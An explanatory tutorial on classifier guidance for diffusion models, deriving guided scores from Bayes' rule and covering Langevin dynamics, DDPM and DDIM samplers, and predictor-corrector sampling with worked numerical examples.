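# Classifier guidance: steering a diffusion model with the gradient of a property's log-probability

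## What is classifier guidance, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model towards samples that have a chosen property. A diffusion model is a generative model, which means it learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new ones that look as though they came from the same collection. It makes each new example by starting from pure random noise and removing the noise a little at a time.

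A generator trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, produces images of dogs, teapots and container ships in roughly the same proportions as the collection. Someone who wants only Pembroke Welsh corgis could generate many pictures and keep only the corgis, but they would need about a thousand pictures for each corgi. They could also retrain the generator with labels, but this takes a lot of compute and they would have to repeat it for each new property.

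Classifier guidance avoids both by nudging the half-finished sample, at every noise-removing step, in the direction that most increases a classifier's estimate of the log-probability that the finished sample will have the property. The generator's weights stay the same, though someone still has to train the classifier. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) groups classifier guidance with the techniques that improve generation at sampling time, without retraining.

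### Densities, conditions and scores

A picture can be represented as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A probability density p(x) assigns a value to every list x, high where samples are common and low where they are rare. It is never negative, and its integral over all possible lists is one.

A conditional probability p(y | x) is the probability of y once x is known. If y stands for "this is a corgi", then p(y | x) is the probability that picture x shows a corgi, which is what a classifier estimates. The user wants something else, namely samples from p(x | y), the density of pictures among corgi pictures only. Bayes' rule connects the two:

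p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y)

Classifier guidance is derived from this equation. The generator supplies p(x), and the classifier supplies p(y | x). The denominator p(y) is the overall share of corgis, which does not depend on the picture.

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate. Drawn as an arrow, it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training a neural network uses the slopes with respect to the network's weights, but guidance keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixels, which measure how the output would change if the pixels changed.

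The score is the gradient of the log of a probability density with respect to the sample. It points towards more probable samples. For a one-dimensional Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean m and variance v, the score at x is (m - x)/v, which points towards the mean and gets larger in magnitude as x gets further from it.

Taking the logarithm before the gradient turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum and removes constants. As Lai and colleagues explain, a network's raw output becomes a valid density only after division by its integral over every possible sample, and for images nobody can compute that integral. The logarithm turns the division into the subtraction of a constant, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So a network can learn a score even when it can't compute the density. The share of corgis, p(y), also drops out because it doesn't depend on the image.

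### Adding noise, and learning to predict it

A diffusion model learns a separate score for each of many noise levels. The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose method goes by the initials DDPM. It mixes a clean sample x_0 with Gaussian noise:

x_t = sqrt(a) x_0 + sqrt(1 - a) noise

Here t is the noise level, running from 0 (clean) to T (almost pure noise), and a (often written alpha-bar) is the signal share, which falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so data with unit variance keep unit variance at every level. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000, with the variance of the noise added at each step growing from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step their signal share is about 0.00004, so about 0.6 per cent of the clean sample's amplitude remains. The formula goes from a clean sample to any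 noise level directly, without running through the steps in between.

The network is trained to predict noise. The trainer picks a clean sample, a random noise level and a random draw of noise, mixes them, and gives the network the mixture together with t. The network outputs its estimate of the noise, and the trainer penalises the squared difference between that estimate and the actual noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the target is always available because the trainer created the corruption. *Generative Models* (2026) adds that the target is all the noise accumulated since the clean sample, not just the latest step's share.

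No network can recover the exact noise, because many clean samples could have led to the same x_t. Under a squared penalty, the best prediction is the average of the possible noises, weighted by their probability given x_t. For example, suppose the clean value is equally likely to be -1 or +1, a = 0.5, and the noised value is 0.5. Either the clean value was +1 and the noise was -0.29, or the clean value was -1 and the noise was 1.71. By Bayes' rule, the first possibility has a probability of 80 per cent. The best prediction is therefore about 0.10, even though the noise must have been either -0.29 or 1.71.

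Guidance requires probabilities like that 80 per cent. A noisy classifier, written p_t(y | x_t), takes a noised sample x_t and estimates the probability that the clean sample it came from has property y. If the property is "the clean value is +1", a perfect noisy classifier would return 0.80 here.

The noise prediction yields two further quantities by simple arithmetic. One is the score at that noise level:

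score = -(predicted noise) / sqrt(1 - a)

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) uses the relation in this form. It holds because the noised versions of a single clean sample x_0 follow a Gaussian with mean sqrt(a) x_0 and variance 1 - a, whose score, by the formula given earlier, is minus the noise divided by sqrt(1 - a). Averaging this score over all the clean samples that could have produced x_t gives the score of the distribution of all noised samples.

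In the toy case, the score at 0.5 is about -0.14, a weak pull towards zero, because this much noise blurs the two clean values into one broad hump that peaks at zero. With less noise, at a = 0.9, the score at the same point is about 4.5, a strong pull towards the +1 side. So the score at high noise reflects the broad outline of the data, and the choice between particular samples comes later.

The other quantity is the denoised average, the mean of all clean samples that could have produced the noised one:

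denoised average = (x_t - sqrt(1 - a) × predicted noise) / sqrt(a)

Tweedie's formula relates this average to the score. In the toy case the average is 0.61, which is not a possible clean sample because the clean data contain only -1 and +1. Likewise, averaging over many candidate images produces a blur. The blur is heavy at high noise, when almost any picture could have produced the noisy image, and clears as a approaches 1.

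*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that, at any one noise level, a network that minimises the error in its noise prediction also minimises the error in the resulting estimate of the clean sample. Across levels the two errors carry different weights, because an error in the predicted noise is multiplied by sqrt((1 - a)/a) in the clean estimate, and that factor is very large near pure noise. The choice of target can therefore matter in practice. Ho and colleagues tried predicting the clean sample directly early in their experiments and got worse pictures.

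### Two ways to remove the noise

Reverse diffusion samples by starting from noise at level T and working down to level 0. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the denoised average, then mixes noise back in to reach the next, slightly lower level. Samplers differ in the noise they mix back in.

The stochastic sampler, DDPM, draws fresh random noise at every step, so two runs from the same starting point end in different samples. It is closely related to Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds random noise scaled to match the step. The deterministic sampler adds back only the noise the network predicted, so the initial noise fully determines the final sample.

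*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced the deterministic sampler, usually called DDIM. Song, Meng and Ermon showed that one trained network can serve both DDPM and DDIM, and that DDIM can skip most of the noise levels, producing good images 10 to 50 times faster. They estimated that DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on a single graphics card. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a rival type of image generator, needed less than a minute because it makes each image in one pass. DDPM and DDIM also need slightly different forms of guidance.

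### Measuring quality, diversity and distance

A steered sampler can fail by producing bad samples or by producing the same few good ones repeatedly. Image researchers mostly use four measures to detect these failures.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between a set of real images and a set of generated images, using the internal features of Inception-V3, an image-recognition network. Lower is better, and both poor image quality and missing variety raise the score.

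The Inception Score is high when the recognition network assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images together cover all the classes. It does not measure variety within a class, so a generator that had memorised a small part of its training data could still score well.

Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated samples that fall within the region occupied by real data. Recall measures diversity as the share of real data that falls within the region occupied by generated samples.

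Dhariwal and Nichol consider these measures useful but imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and warn that small differences in implementation can change FID. FID also depends on the choice of reference images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model of Ho and colleagues had an FID of 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. FID and the Inception Score both rely on Inception-V3, an image classifier, so they may overrate a method that steers by what a classifier recognises.

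Theoretical work more often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two densities directly. The divergence from p to q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples drawn from p. It is zero only when the two agree, and infinite if p puts probability where q has none. Swapping p and q generally changes the value. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.51 from p to q and 0.37 from q to p, using natural logs.

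### From a second function to a classifier, 2015 to 2021

The idea dates from the paper that introduced diffusion models, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015). The paper also showed how to sample from the model's density multiplied by a second function r(x). If r varies slowly compared with the narrow Gaussian of a single reverse step, the step keeps its spread and its mean shifts by the step's variance times the gradient of log r. Replacing r with a classifier's probability gives the guided step. The paper instead used the method to clean up noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and fill a hole of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph of tree bark. It also used the same r at every noise level, whereas a classifier for noisy inputs changes with the level.

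*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) built a generator from a learned score and Langevin dynamics, without modeling the density itself. *Score-Based Generative Modeling Through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach and DDPM into one framework and wrote the conditional score as the sum of the generator's ordinary score and the gradient of log p_t(y | x_t) with respect to x_t. The second term is the guidance gradient, which *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025) describes as a correction to the score.

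To test the sum, Song and colleagues trained an image classifier on very small CIFAR-10 pictures at many noise levels, with the level as an extra input. They combined it with a generator trained without labels and ran 2,000 sampling steps. The same generator produced grids of recognisable automobiles and grids of recognisable horses. They also used the framework to fill in missing parts of photographs and colour grey ones.

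Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, made the method work on ImageNet at up to 512 by 512 pixels and gave it its name. They wanted diffusion models to be able to trade some diversity for better-looking samples, as GANs already could. They built their classifiers from the half of the generator's architecture that shrinks the image, trained them on noised images, and multiplied the guidance gradient by an adjustable number, the guidance scale s. At 128 by 128 pixels, guidance cut their model's FID from 5.91 to 2.97, compared with 3.36 for the best GAN in their comparison.

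That generator had been trained with class labels, so guidance was improving a model that could already produce a chosen class on its own. Getting a corgi from a generator trained without labels is harder. The experiments included such a generator, and the unscaled gradient was too weak to guide it. The classifier gave the finished samples a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended class, but they did not look like that class until the guidance scale was raised above 1.

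## How does following a score with added noise produce samples?

A score gives a direction at every point, but a sampler also needs a rule for moving. Langevin dynamics applies the same rule over and over:

x' = x + (e/2) score(x) + sqrt(e) z

Here x is the current point, x' is the next one, e is a small step size, and z is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with variance one in every coordinate. The method comes from physics, where it is used to simulate molecules in a fluid. In that setting, the score represents a force and z represents the jostling of the surrounding molecules. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, describe the method as "noisy gradient ascent" on the log-density. Many papers use h = e/2 as the step size, which makes the two terms h score(x) and sqrt(2h) z.

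The noise is proportional to the square root of the step size e because the variances of independent draws add up. Halving e and doubling the number of steps leaves the total pull and the total variance of the noise about the same. The sum of the step sizes therefore acts as elapsed time. A hundred steps at e = 0.1 and a thousand steps at e = 0.01 both last 10 units of time.

### Why the target density stays put

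Suppose a very large number of points follow the rule at once, and let q(x) be their current density. For very small steps, the Fokker–Planck equation describes how q changes. In one dimension, q falls wherever more probability flows out than in, and the flow to the right past the point x is

flow = (1/2) score(x) q(x) - (1/2) (slope of q at x)

The first term is the pull of the score. The second comes from the noise: more points wander out of a crowded region than into it, so random motion produces a net flow from high density to low. The slope of q equals q times the slope of log q, and the slope of log q is the score of q. So the flow is also

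flow = (1/2) q(x) × (score of the target - score of q)

When q equals the target density, the two scores cancel at every point, so no probability flows and q stays the same. Otherwise, the KL divergence from q to the target falls at a rate equal to half the average squared difference between the two scores, and it keeps falling until they match. The same holds in many dimensions, where the flow is a vector instead of a number.

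The cancellation needs exactly the right amount of noise. If the noise has variance c × e instead of e, the flow vanishes when the score of q equals the target's score divided by c, so q is proportional to the target density raised to the power 1/c. Halving the variance of the noise therefore squares the density (up to a constant), and the samples cluster more tightly around the same peaks. Without noise, the rule becomes an optimiser that moves each point to a nearby peak and keeps it there. For a standard normal target with e = 0.1, each noiseless step multiplies x by 0.95, so every run converges to zero, with less than 1 per cent of the original distance left after 100 steps.

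The peak of the density may also look nothing like a sample. Song and Ermon show that points drawn from a D-dimensional Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each dimension, lie about sqrt(D) × σ from the peak, and that this distance has a spread of only about 0.7σ. For lists of 3,072 numbers and σ = 1, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the peak.

### What a finite step costs

The argument so far assumes very small steps. A real step shifts the resting distribution, and for a standard normal target the shift has an exact formula. The score is -x, so the rule becomes

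x' = (1 - e/2) x + sqrt(e) z

If the points have variance v now, they have variance (1 - e/2)² v + e after one step. The variance stops changing when those two are equal, which gives

v = 1 / (1 - e/4)

The correct variance is 1, but the formula gives 1.026 at e = 0.1 and 1.111 at e = 0.4. The samples spread too widely because the score doesn't act on the noise added in one step until the next. At e = 2, the old position has no effect on the new one, so each new point is pure noise with variance 2. At e = 4 and above, the variance grows without limit.

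Smaller steps reduce the error but make the sampler slower. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) uses the same example and finds that successive points have a correlation of 1 - e/2. The correlation with the starting point falls below 0.05 after 14 steps at e = 0.4 and after 59 steps at e = 0.1.

In several dimensions, the target's narrowest direction limits the step size. For any Gaussian, the limit is four times the smallest variance, by the formulas in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018). If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another, e must stay below 0.0004, and the sampler then needs thousands of steps to cross the wide direction.

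The error also adds up over dimensions. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) gives the KL divergence from the resting distribution to a Gaussian target. For the standard normal at e = 0.1, it is 0.00016 per coordinate, which adds up to 0.5 for an image of 3,072 numbers. At e = 0.4, the total for the same image is 8.8. However, *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) argues that the step may not need to be very small when the quantities of interest depend on only a few coordinates. The normal example is consistent with this, since at e = 0.1 the variance of any one pixel is 2.6 per cent too large, however many pixels there are.

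An accept-or-reject test after each step removes the error. *Metropolis-adjusted interacting particle sampling* (2023) describes a version in which the sampler treats x' as a proposal and sometimes stays at x. In high dimensions, it works best when the step size lets about 57 per cent of proposals pass. But the test compares the density at the two points, and a score network does not output densities, so image generators usually skip the test and accept a small bias.

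### Why plain Langevin dynamics fails on images

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, 2019) identified two bigger problems than step size.

Langevin dynamics moves very slowly between separated groups of data. Song and Ermon tested it on a mixture of two round Gaussians, each with variance one per coordinate, with one fifth of the data centred on (-5, -5) and four fifths on (5, 5). They gave the sampler the exact scores, so learning errors can't explain the result, but it still drew samples from the two Gaussians in the wrong proportions.

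This happens because constant factors drop out of a score, just as the normalising integral does. Near the smaller hump, the density is almost exactly 0.2 times a Gaussian, so the 0.2 drops out and the score there doesn't reflect the humps' relative sizes. Those sizes affect the score only in the valley between the humps, where the density is less than a ten-billionth of its value at either peak. Points almost never enter the valley during sampling, so the proportions in the output depend mostly on where the points started.

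The other problem is that networks learn scores badly where data are rare. Training penalises the average error over the data, so an error in an empty region adds almost nothing to the loss. When Song and Ermon trained a network on samples from the two humps, its scores were reliable only close to the centres. An image sampler starts from random pixels, far from any training image, so its first steps follow a bad score.

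Real photographs add a further difficulty because they probably occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel lists. If so, the score of the clean data does not exist. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the training loss fluctuated irregularly. It settled once Song and Ermon added noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. However, plain Langevin dynamics at that single noise level still failed to generate reasonable images.

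### Running it through decreasing noise levels

Heavy noise helps with both problems. It fills the empty regions with training examples and merges separated humps into one. But a sampler that targets heavily noised data produces heavily noised samples. Song and Ermon therefore trained one network on many noise levels and ran Langevin dynamics at each level, from heaviest to lightest, starting each run where the previous one ended. They called this annealed Langevin dynamics.

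Their scheme adds noise of standard deviation σ without shrinking the image. This is equivalent to dividing the DDPM mixture by sqrt(a), with σ = sqrt((1 - a)/a). For images they used ten noise levels from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01, with 100 steps at each. The step size was 0.2 σ², falling from 0.2 to 0.00002. Making the step size proportional to σ² keeps the ratio between the score's pull and the added noise roughly constant, because the score grows as 1/σ. It also keeps the relative bias constant. For a dataset with a single point, the variance would settle about 5 per cent too high at every level.

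In the two-hump example, sampling with ten noise levels from σ = 10 to σ = 0.1 recovered the correct proportions. The centres are about 14 units apart, so at σ = 10 the humps merge into one broad hump, whose score does depend on the proportions 0.2 and 0.8. The points spread out accordingly while they can still move freely, then separate into two groups as the noise falls.

The first noise level must be high enough for this to work, and in the 2019 image experiments, which started at σ = 1, it was too low. Song and Ermon's follow-up treated each training image as the centre of its own hump of probability and bounded how much one hump contributes to the score near another. CIFAR-10 images typically lie about 18 units apart. At σ = 1 the contribution is below 10^-17, so the other images have almost no effect on the sampler. They recommended starting with σ equal to the largest distance between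 any two training images, which is about 50 for CIFAR-10.

One experiment tested how the starting noise level, σ, affects the diversity of samples. To rule out learning errors, it placed a Gaussian on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and used the exact scores. The samples were on average 10.1 units apart when sampling started at σ = 1 and 18.7 when it started at σ = 50, compared with 17.8 for the real images. Starting with too little noise can therefore greatly reduce diversity even when the scores are exact.

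Samples from neighbouring noise levels must also overlap. In high dimensions, the samples at each level lie in a thin shell, as with the 55-unit distance above, and with ten levels the shells don't overlap. For CIFAR-10, Song and Ermon's spacing rule implies a ratio of about 1.04 between neighbouring levels, or roughly 220 levels between 50 and 0.01.

Together with other changes to the network and training, this reduced the FID on CIFAR-10 from 25.32 to 10.87. Part of the gain came from a final step that replaces the sample with its denoised average. Without that step, the new model's FID was 31.75, although the pictures look the same, so invisible noise can affect FID comparisons between samplers.

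### The two reverse equations

Annealed Langevin dynamics approaches equilibrium at each noise level before it moves on. Reverse diffusion avoids that wait, and the flow formula explains how.

In DDPM, one step of adding noise multiplies the sample by sqrt(1 - b) and adds noise of a small variance b. For small b, sqrt(1 - b) is about 1 - b/2, so the step is

x' = (1 - b/2) x + sqrt(b) z

This is the Langevin rule for a standard normal target with e = b. Adding noise to data is itself Langevin dynamics, and it carries any starting distribution towards the standard normal. By the flow formula, the density of the noised samples changes exactly as if each point moved, without any randomness, by

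-(b/2) (x + score_t(x))

where score_t is the score of the data at noise level t. To undo a deterministic motion, one only has to run it backwards. Reversing the sign gives a rule that removes noise and takes the whole population of points through the same sequence of densities in the opposite order.

Song and colleagues wrote this as a differential equation, together with a stochastic one that rests on a 1982 result by Brian Anderson. With β(t) for the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and dw for the random increment over a short time, the equations are

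forward: dx = -(1/2) β x dt + sqrt(β) dw

reverse, stochastic: dx = [-(1/2) β x - β score_t(x)] dt + sqrt(β) dw

reverse, deterministic: dx = [-(1/2) β x - (1/2) β score_t(x)] dt

Time runs from T down to 0 in both reverse equations, so dt is negative. The equations have the same marginals, meaning that samples have the same density at every noise level under either equation, although their individual paths differ. DDPM approximates the stochastic equation in a finite number of steps, and DDIM does the same for the deterministic one.

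The two equations differ by exactly one Langevin step. With b for β times the length of a short time step, the changes to x are:

| Step | Rescaling | Pull along the score | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | (b/2) x | (b/2) score_t(x) | none |
| Langevin, with e = b | none | (b/2) score_t(x) | sqrt(b) z |
| Stochastic | (b/2) x | b score_t(x) | sqrt(b) z |

The third row is the sum of the first two. Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4. At a = 0.5 the noised data have variance 2.5, so the score at x = 1 is -0.4. With b = 0.02, the deterministic step adds 0.010 for the rescaling and subtracts 0.004 for the score, which moves the point to 1.006. The Langevin step subtracts another 0.004 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The stochastic sampler does both and ends at 1.002 plus the noise.

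The split also explains why the marginals agree. The deterministic part carries the points from the density at one noise level to the density at the next. The Langevin part moves the points toward the density at the current level and, once they have that density, leaves it unchanged. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, call the split a standard fact and use it to recast guidance as a combination of the same two parts with a changed scale.

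This argument holds for a Langevin part of any size. A sampler could take half a Langevin step per level, or three, and in theory the marginals would stay the same. *Score Matching and Guidance* (Holderrieth and Shprints, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the stochastic reverse equation as one choice of noise among many.

The choice between the deterministic and stochastic samplers matters in practice because networks learn scores imperfectly and samplers take finite steps. Suppose the clean data are standard normal. Then every noised version is also standard normal, score_t(x) is -x, and the deterministic sampler does not move the points, so any that mistakenly start with a variance of 1.1 keep it. The stochastic sampler in this case is plain Langevin dynamics. Over the thousand steps used by Ho and colleagues, it runs for about 10 units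 of time, which shrinks the excess variance from 0.1 to less than 0.00001, apart from a small bias caused by the finite step size. However, if the score is wrong, Langevin steps pull the points towards the wrong density.

### Predictor-corrector sampling

Song and colleagues made this repair a separate stage of the sampler. At each noise level, a predictor, which can use either reverse equation, moves the sample to the next level. A corrector then takes one or more Langevin steps at the new level. Annealed Langevin dynamics is the special case with only a corrector, and DDPM is the special case with only a predictor.

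They compared the options on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of model. One used the 2019 scheme, which adds noise without shrinking the image, and the other used the DDPM scheme. Each sampler in the table evaluated the network 2,000 times, except those that used 1,000 predictor steps alone.

| Sampler | FID, 2019 scheme | FID, DDPM scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic predictor, 1,000 steps | 4.79 | 3.21 |
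| Stochastic predictor, 2,000 steps | 4.74 | 3.19 |
| Deterministic predictor, 1,000 steps | 15.41 | 3.59 |
| Deterministic predictor, 2,000 steps | 10.54 | 3.23 |
| Corrector only, 2,000 steps | 20.43 | 19.06 |
| Stochastic predictor and corrector, 1,000 steps each | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| Deterministic predictor and corrector, 1,000 steps each | 3.51 | 3.06 |

Langevin steps alone did badly because two steps at each of 1,000 noise levels are too few to reach equilibrium. Adding them to the deterministic predictor cut the FID from 15.41 to 3.51 under the 2019 scheme.

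The evidence for adding a corrector to the stochastic predictor is much weaker under the DDPM scheme. The models were trained on only 1,000 noise levels, so the 2,000-step predictors had to interpolate between them, and a different way of interpolating gave the stochastic predictor an FID of 3.10, better than the 3.18 it reached with a corrector. The corrector also had very little effect on this predictor because its best steps were tiny. Song and colleagues set the step size through the ratio of pull to noise, and the step size grows with the square of that ratio. The best ratio for the stochastic predictor was 0.16 under the 2019 scheme but 0.01 under the DDPM scheme. The deterministic predictor worked best with a ratio of 0.04 under the DDPM scheme and gained more from a corrector, which cut its FID from 3.59 to 3.06, the lowest figure under that scheme.

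Song and colleagues found that deterministic samplers usually had a worse FID than stochastic ones unless they used a corrector. About five years later, Holderrieth and Shprints tell students that deterministic sampling often gives the best results and that noise is optional. Both may be right, because the deterministic sampler's disadvantage in the table depended heavily on the noise scheme and the number of steps.

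### A moving target and a fixed time

Reverse diffusion uses Langevin steps, but unlike Langevin dynamics, it has a new target at every step and stops at t = 0 after a number of steps the user chose beforehand. Langevin dynamics has one fixed target and may start anywhere. Its samples are correct only after it has run long enough for the starting point to stop mattering, and nobody knows in advance how long that takes.

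The sampler starts at equilibrium, so it does not have to wait to reach it. At level T the noised data are almost exactly standard normal, and a computer can draw from a standard normal directly. As the target then changes, the deterministic part moves the points along with it. Holderrieth and Shprints describe Langevin dynamics as the special case in which the target stays constant and the deterministic part is zero.

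The Langevin part of the stochastic sampler could not reach equilibrium by itself. It runs for about 10 units of time over all of DDPM sampling, and for about 0.1 in the last hundred steps. The time needed to cross between separated humps grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of peak density to valley density, so crossing between the two humps at (-5, -5) and (5, 5) would take billions of units. The proportions between such groups are therefore set while the noise is still heavy enough to merge them. If the score at those noise levels is wrong, too many points end up in one group, and Langevin steps at low noise cannot move them back.

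The deterministic part keeps the distribution of the points matched to the target as the noise level changes only if the scores at all levels come from the same noising process. A guided sampler adds a classifier's gradient to each score, so the resulting sums must also be the scores of a single noising process.

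## How does a classifier's gradient turn a general sampler into a conditional one?

Adding noise to only the corgi photographs would give a separate series of densities, p_t(x_t | y), one for each noise level. These densities all come from a single noising process, so a sampler that followed their scores would produce corgis. Classifier guidance builds those scores from the general generator and a noisy classifier.

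### Bayes' rule at every noise level

Bayes' rule applies to noised samples just as it does to clean ones:

p_t(x_t | y) = p_t(x_t) p_t(y | x_t) / p(y)

The denominator is the same at every noise level, since noise leaves a photograph's label unchanged. As with clean samples, it drops out when the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the gradient removes constants. With g_t(x) for the guidance gradient, the result is

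score_t(x | y) = score_t(x) + g_t(x)

In words, the conditional score is the unconditional score plus the guidance gradient. Song and colleagues put this sum in place of the score in the reverse equations. The stochastic equation becomes

dx = [-(1/2) β x - β (score_t(x) + g_t(x))] dt + sqrt(β) dw

and the deterministic one has half the pull and no noise term. The rest of the sampler stays as it was, so the same predictors and Langevin correctors still work.

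*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) uses the size of the term that guidance adds to measure how much the label can change the denoising at a given noise level. This term is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, so where it is small, the label gives the sampler almost no extra direction.

### What the classifier has to output

The sum is exact only if the classifier outputs the right probability for a noised image. Suppose a clean sample x_0 has property y with probability p(y | x_0). The noising process ignores labels, so for anyone who already has x_0, the noised version x_t adds no information about y. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names this conditional independence, together with Bayes' rule, as the basis of the decomposition. It follows that

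p_t(y | x_t) = average of p(y | x_0) over the clean samples that could have produced x_t

where the average weights each clean sample by its probability given x_t.

In the earlier toy case, with clean values of -1 and +1, the averaging produces a slope that p(y | x_0) lacks. If y means "the clean value is +1", then p(y | x_0) is 0 or 1 and has no slope, because the clean values are two isolated points. The average changes smoothly with the noised value. At a = 0.5 and a noised value of 0.5, the average is 0.80 and the slope of its logarithm is 0.55. Adding this slope to the unconditional score of -0.14 gives 0.41, which is the score of the noised +1 values on their own.

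A network can learn the average from individual yes-or-no labels, without anyone computing it. Song and colleagues trained their noisy classifier with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If 80 of every 100 noised samples near x_t came from class y, the average loss there is lowest when the network outputs 0.80 for y.

The classifier must be trained on images noised in the same way as those in the sampler. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained each classifier with the same noising process as the generator it would guide. They also cropped the training images at random to reduce overfitting. A classifier trained only on clean photographs does not estimate the probability of a label given a noisy image, so using it for guidance requires further approximations. Even with noised training images, a low classification loss does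 not guarantee an accurate gradient, as *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) points out.

### Two classes on a line

A one-dimensional example makes it possible to check the sum exactly. Take two equally common classes, each a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on -m and +m, and let y be the class at +m. Then

p(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-2 m x))

unconditional score = -x + m tanh(m x)

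guidance gradient = 2 m (1 - p(y | x))

and the conditional score should be m - x, the score of a single Gaussian centred on m. For m = 2 the values are as follows.

| x | p(y given x) | Unconditional score | Guidance gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 3.999 | 4.0 |
| -0.5 | 0.119 | -1.023 | 3.523 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.023 | 0.477 | 1.5 |
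| 2 | 0.9997 | -0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0 |

At x = 0.5 the sample is already on the target class's side, so most of the pull towards that class comes from the unconditional score, and the classifier's gradient adds a little. At x = -0.5 the unconditional score points towards the wrong class, so the gradient has to be larger than the score to move the sample towards the target class.

The unconditional score is the average of the class scores, weighted by the probability of each class given x, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) proves for mixtures. At x = 0.5 the two class scores are 1.5 and -2.5, so the unconditional score is 0.881 × 1.5 - 0.119 × 2.5 = 1.023. Adding the guidance gradient for one class replaces this average with that class's own score.

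The table also shows why guidance uses the log of the probability. At x = -2, the probability has a slope of only 0.001, so its gradient would barely move the sample. The log-probability has a slope of almost 4 there, which is strong enough to pull a sample out of the middle of the wrong class.

The formulas hold at every noise level, because noising keeps each class's variance at 1 and moves the centres to -sqrt(a) m and +sqrt(a) m. At a = 0.01 the centres are only 0.4 apart, and the gradient is below 0.4 everywhere. The gradient grows as the noise falls and the classes separate, then shrinks for any sample that has settled in the right class.

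Over a whole run, these pushes change where a sample ends up. In one dimension, the paths of the deterministic sampler never cross, so each sample keeps its rank. A sample that starts at -0.5 has 31 per cent of the standard normal below it. Without guidance, it ends near -1.7, which has 31 per cent of the two-class mixture below it. With the exact gradient, it ends near 1.5, which has 31 per cent of the class centred on +2 below it.

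### Guiding the stochastic sampler by moving the mean

Dhariwal and Nichol derived guidance separately for the stochastic and deterministic samplers. An unguided stochastic step draws x_(t-1) from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance Σ depend on x_t. In their models Σ holds a separate variance for each pixel, because the network learns the variances within limits set by the noise schedule. A step conditioned on y has the density

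p(x_(t-1) | x_t, y) = Z p(x_(t-1) | x_t) p_(t-1)(y | x_(t-1))

where the constant Z makes the density integrate to one. The classifier in this formula needs only x_(t-1). Since x_t is the same sample with more noise, it adds nothing about the label.

Sampling from this product exactly is usually intractable, so Dhariwal and Nichol approximated the classifier's part. Close to μ, the log-probability is roughly a straight line:

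log p(y | x) = constant + (x - μ) g

where g is the guidance gradient at μ. The log of the unguided Gaussian is -(x - μ)²/(2Σ) plus a constant. For a single pixel, adding the two and completing the square gives

-(x - μ)²/(2Σ) + (x - μ) g = -(x - μ - Σg)²/(2Σ) + Σg²/2

The last term does not depend on x, so it can be folded into the constant Z. The remaining terms are the log of a Gaussian with the same variance and its mean shifted from μ to μ + Σg. Maleki and Pourmoazemi prove the general identity, which also covers noise correlated between pixels. Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the gradient by the guidance scale s, which makes the mean μ + sΣg.

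The approximation holds when the curvature of the log-probability is small compared with 1/Σ, so the gradient barely changes over the spread of one step. This is true when the sampler takes many small steps.

In the two-class example, the formula's error grows with Σ. Suppose the unguided mean is 0, where the gradient is 2 and changes fastest. With Σ = 0.01, a typical value from the middle of the DDPM schedule, the formula moves the mean by 0.020, while the exact conditional step would move it by 0.019. With Σ = 0.3, about what a sampler with one-fortieth as many steps would need, the formula moves it by 0.60, while the exact step would move it by 0.34.

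The derivation evaluates the gradient at μ, but the published algorithm evaluates it at the current sample x_t, which makes little difference when steps are short.

### Guiding the deterministic sampler by changing the predicted noise

DDIM adds no fresh noise, so Σ is zero and a shift of sΣg would be zero too. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore went back to the relation between the score and the predicted noise, score = -(predicted noise) / sqrt(1 - a). To raise the score by s g, the sampler lowers the predicted noise:

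guided noise = predicted noise - sqrt(1 - a) × s × g

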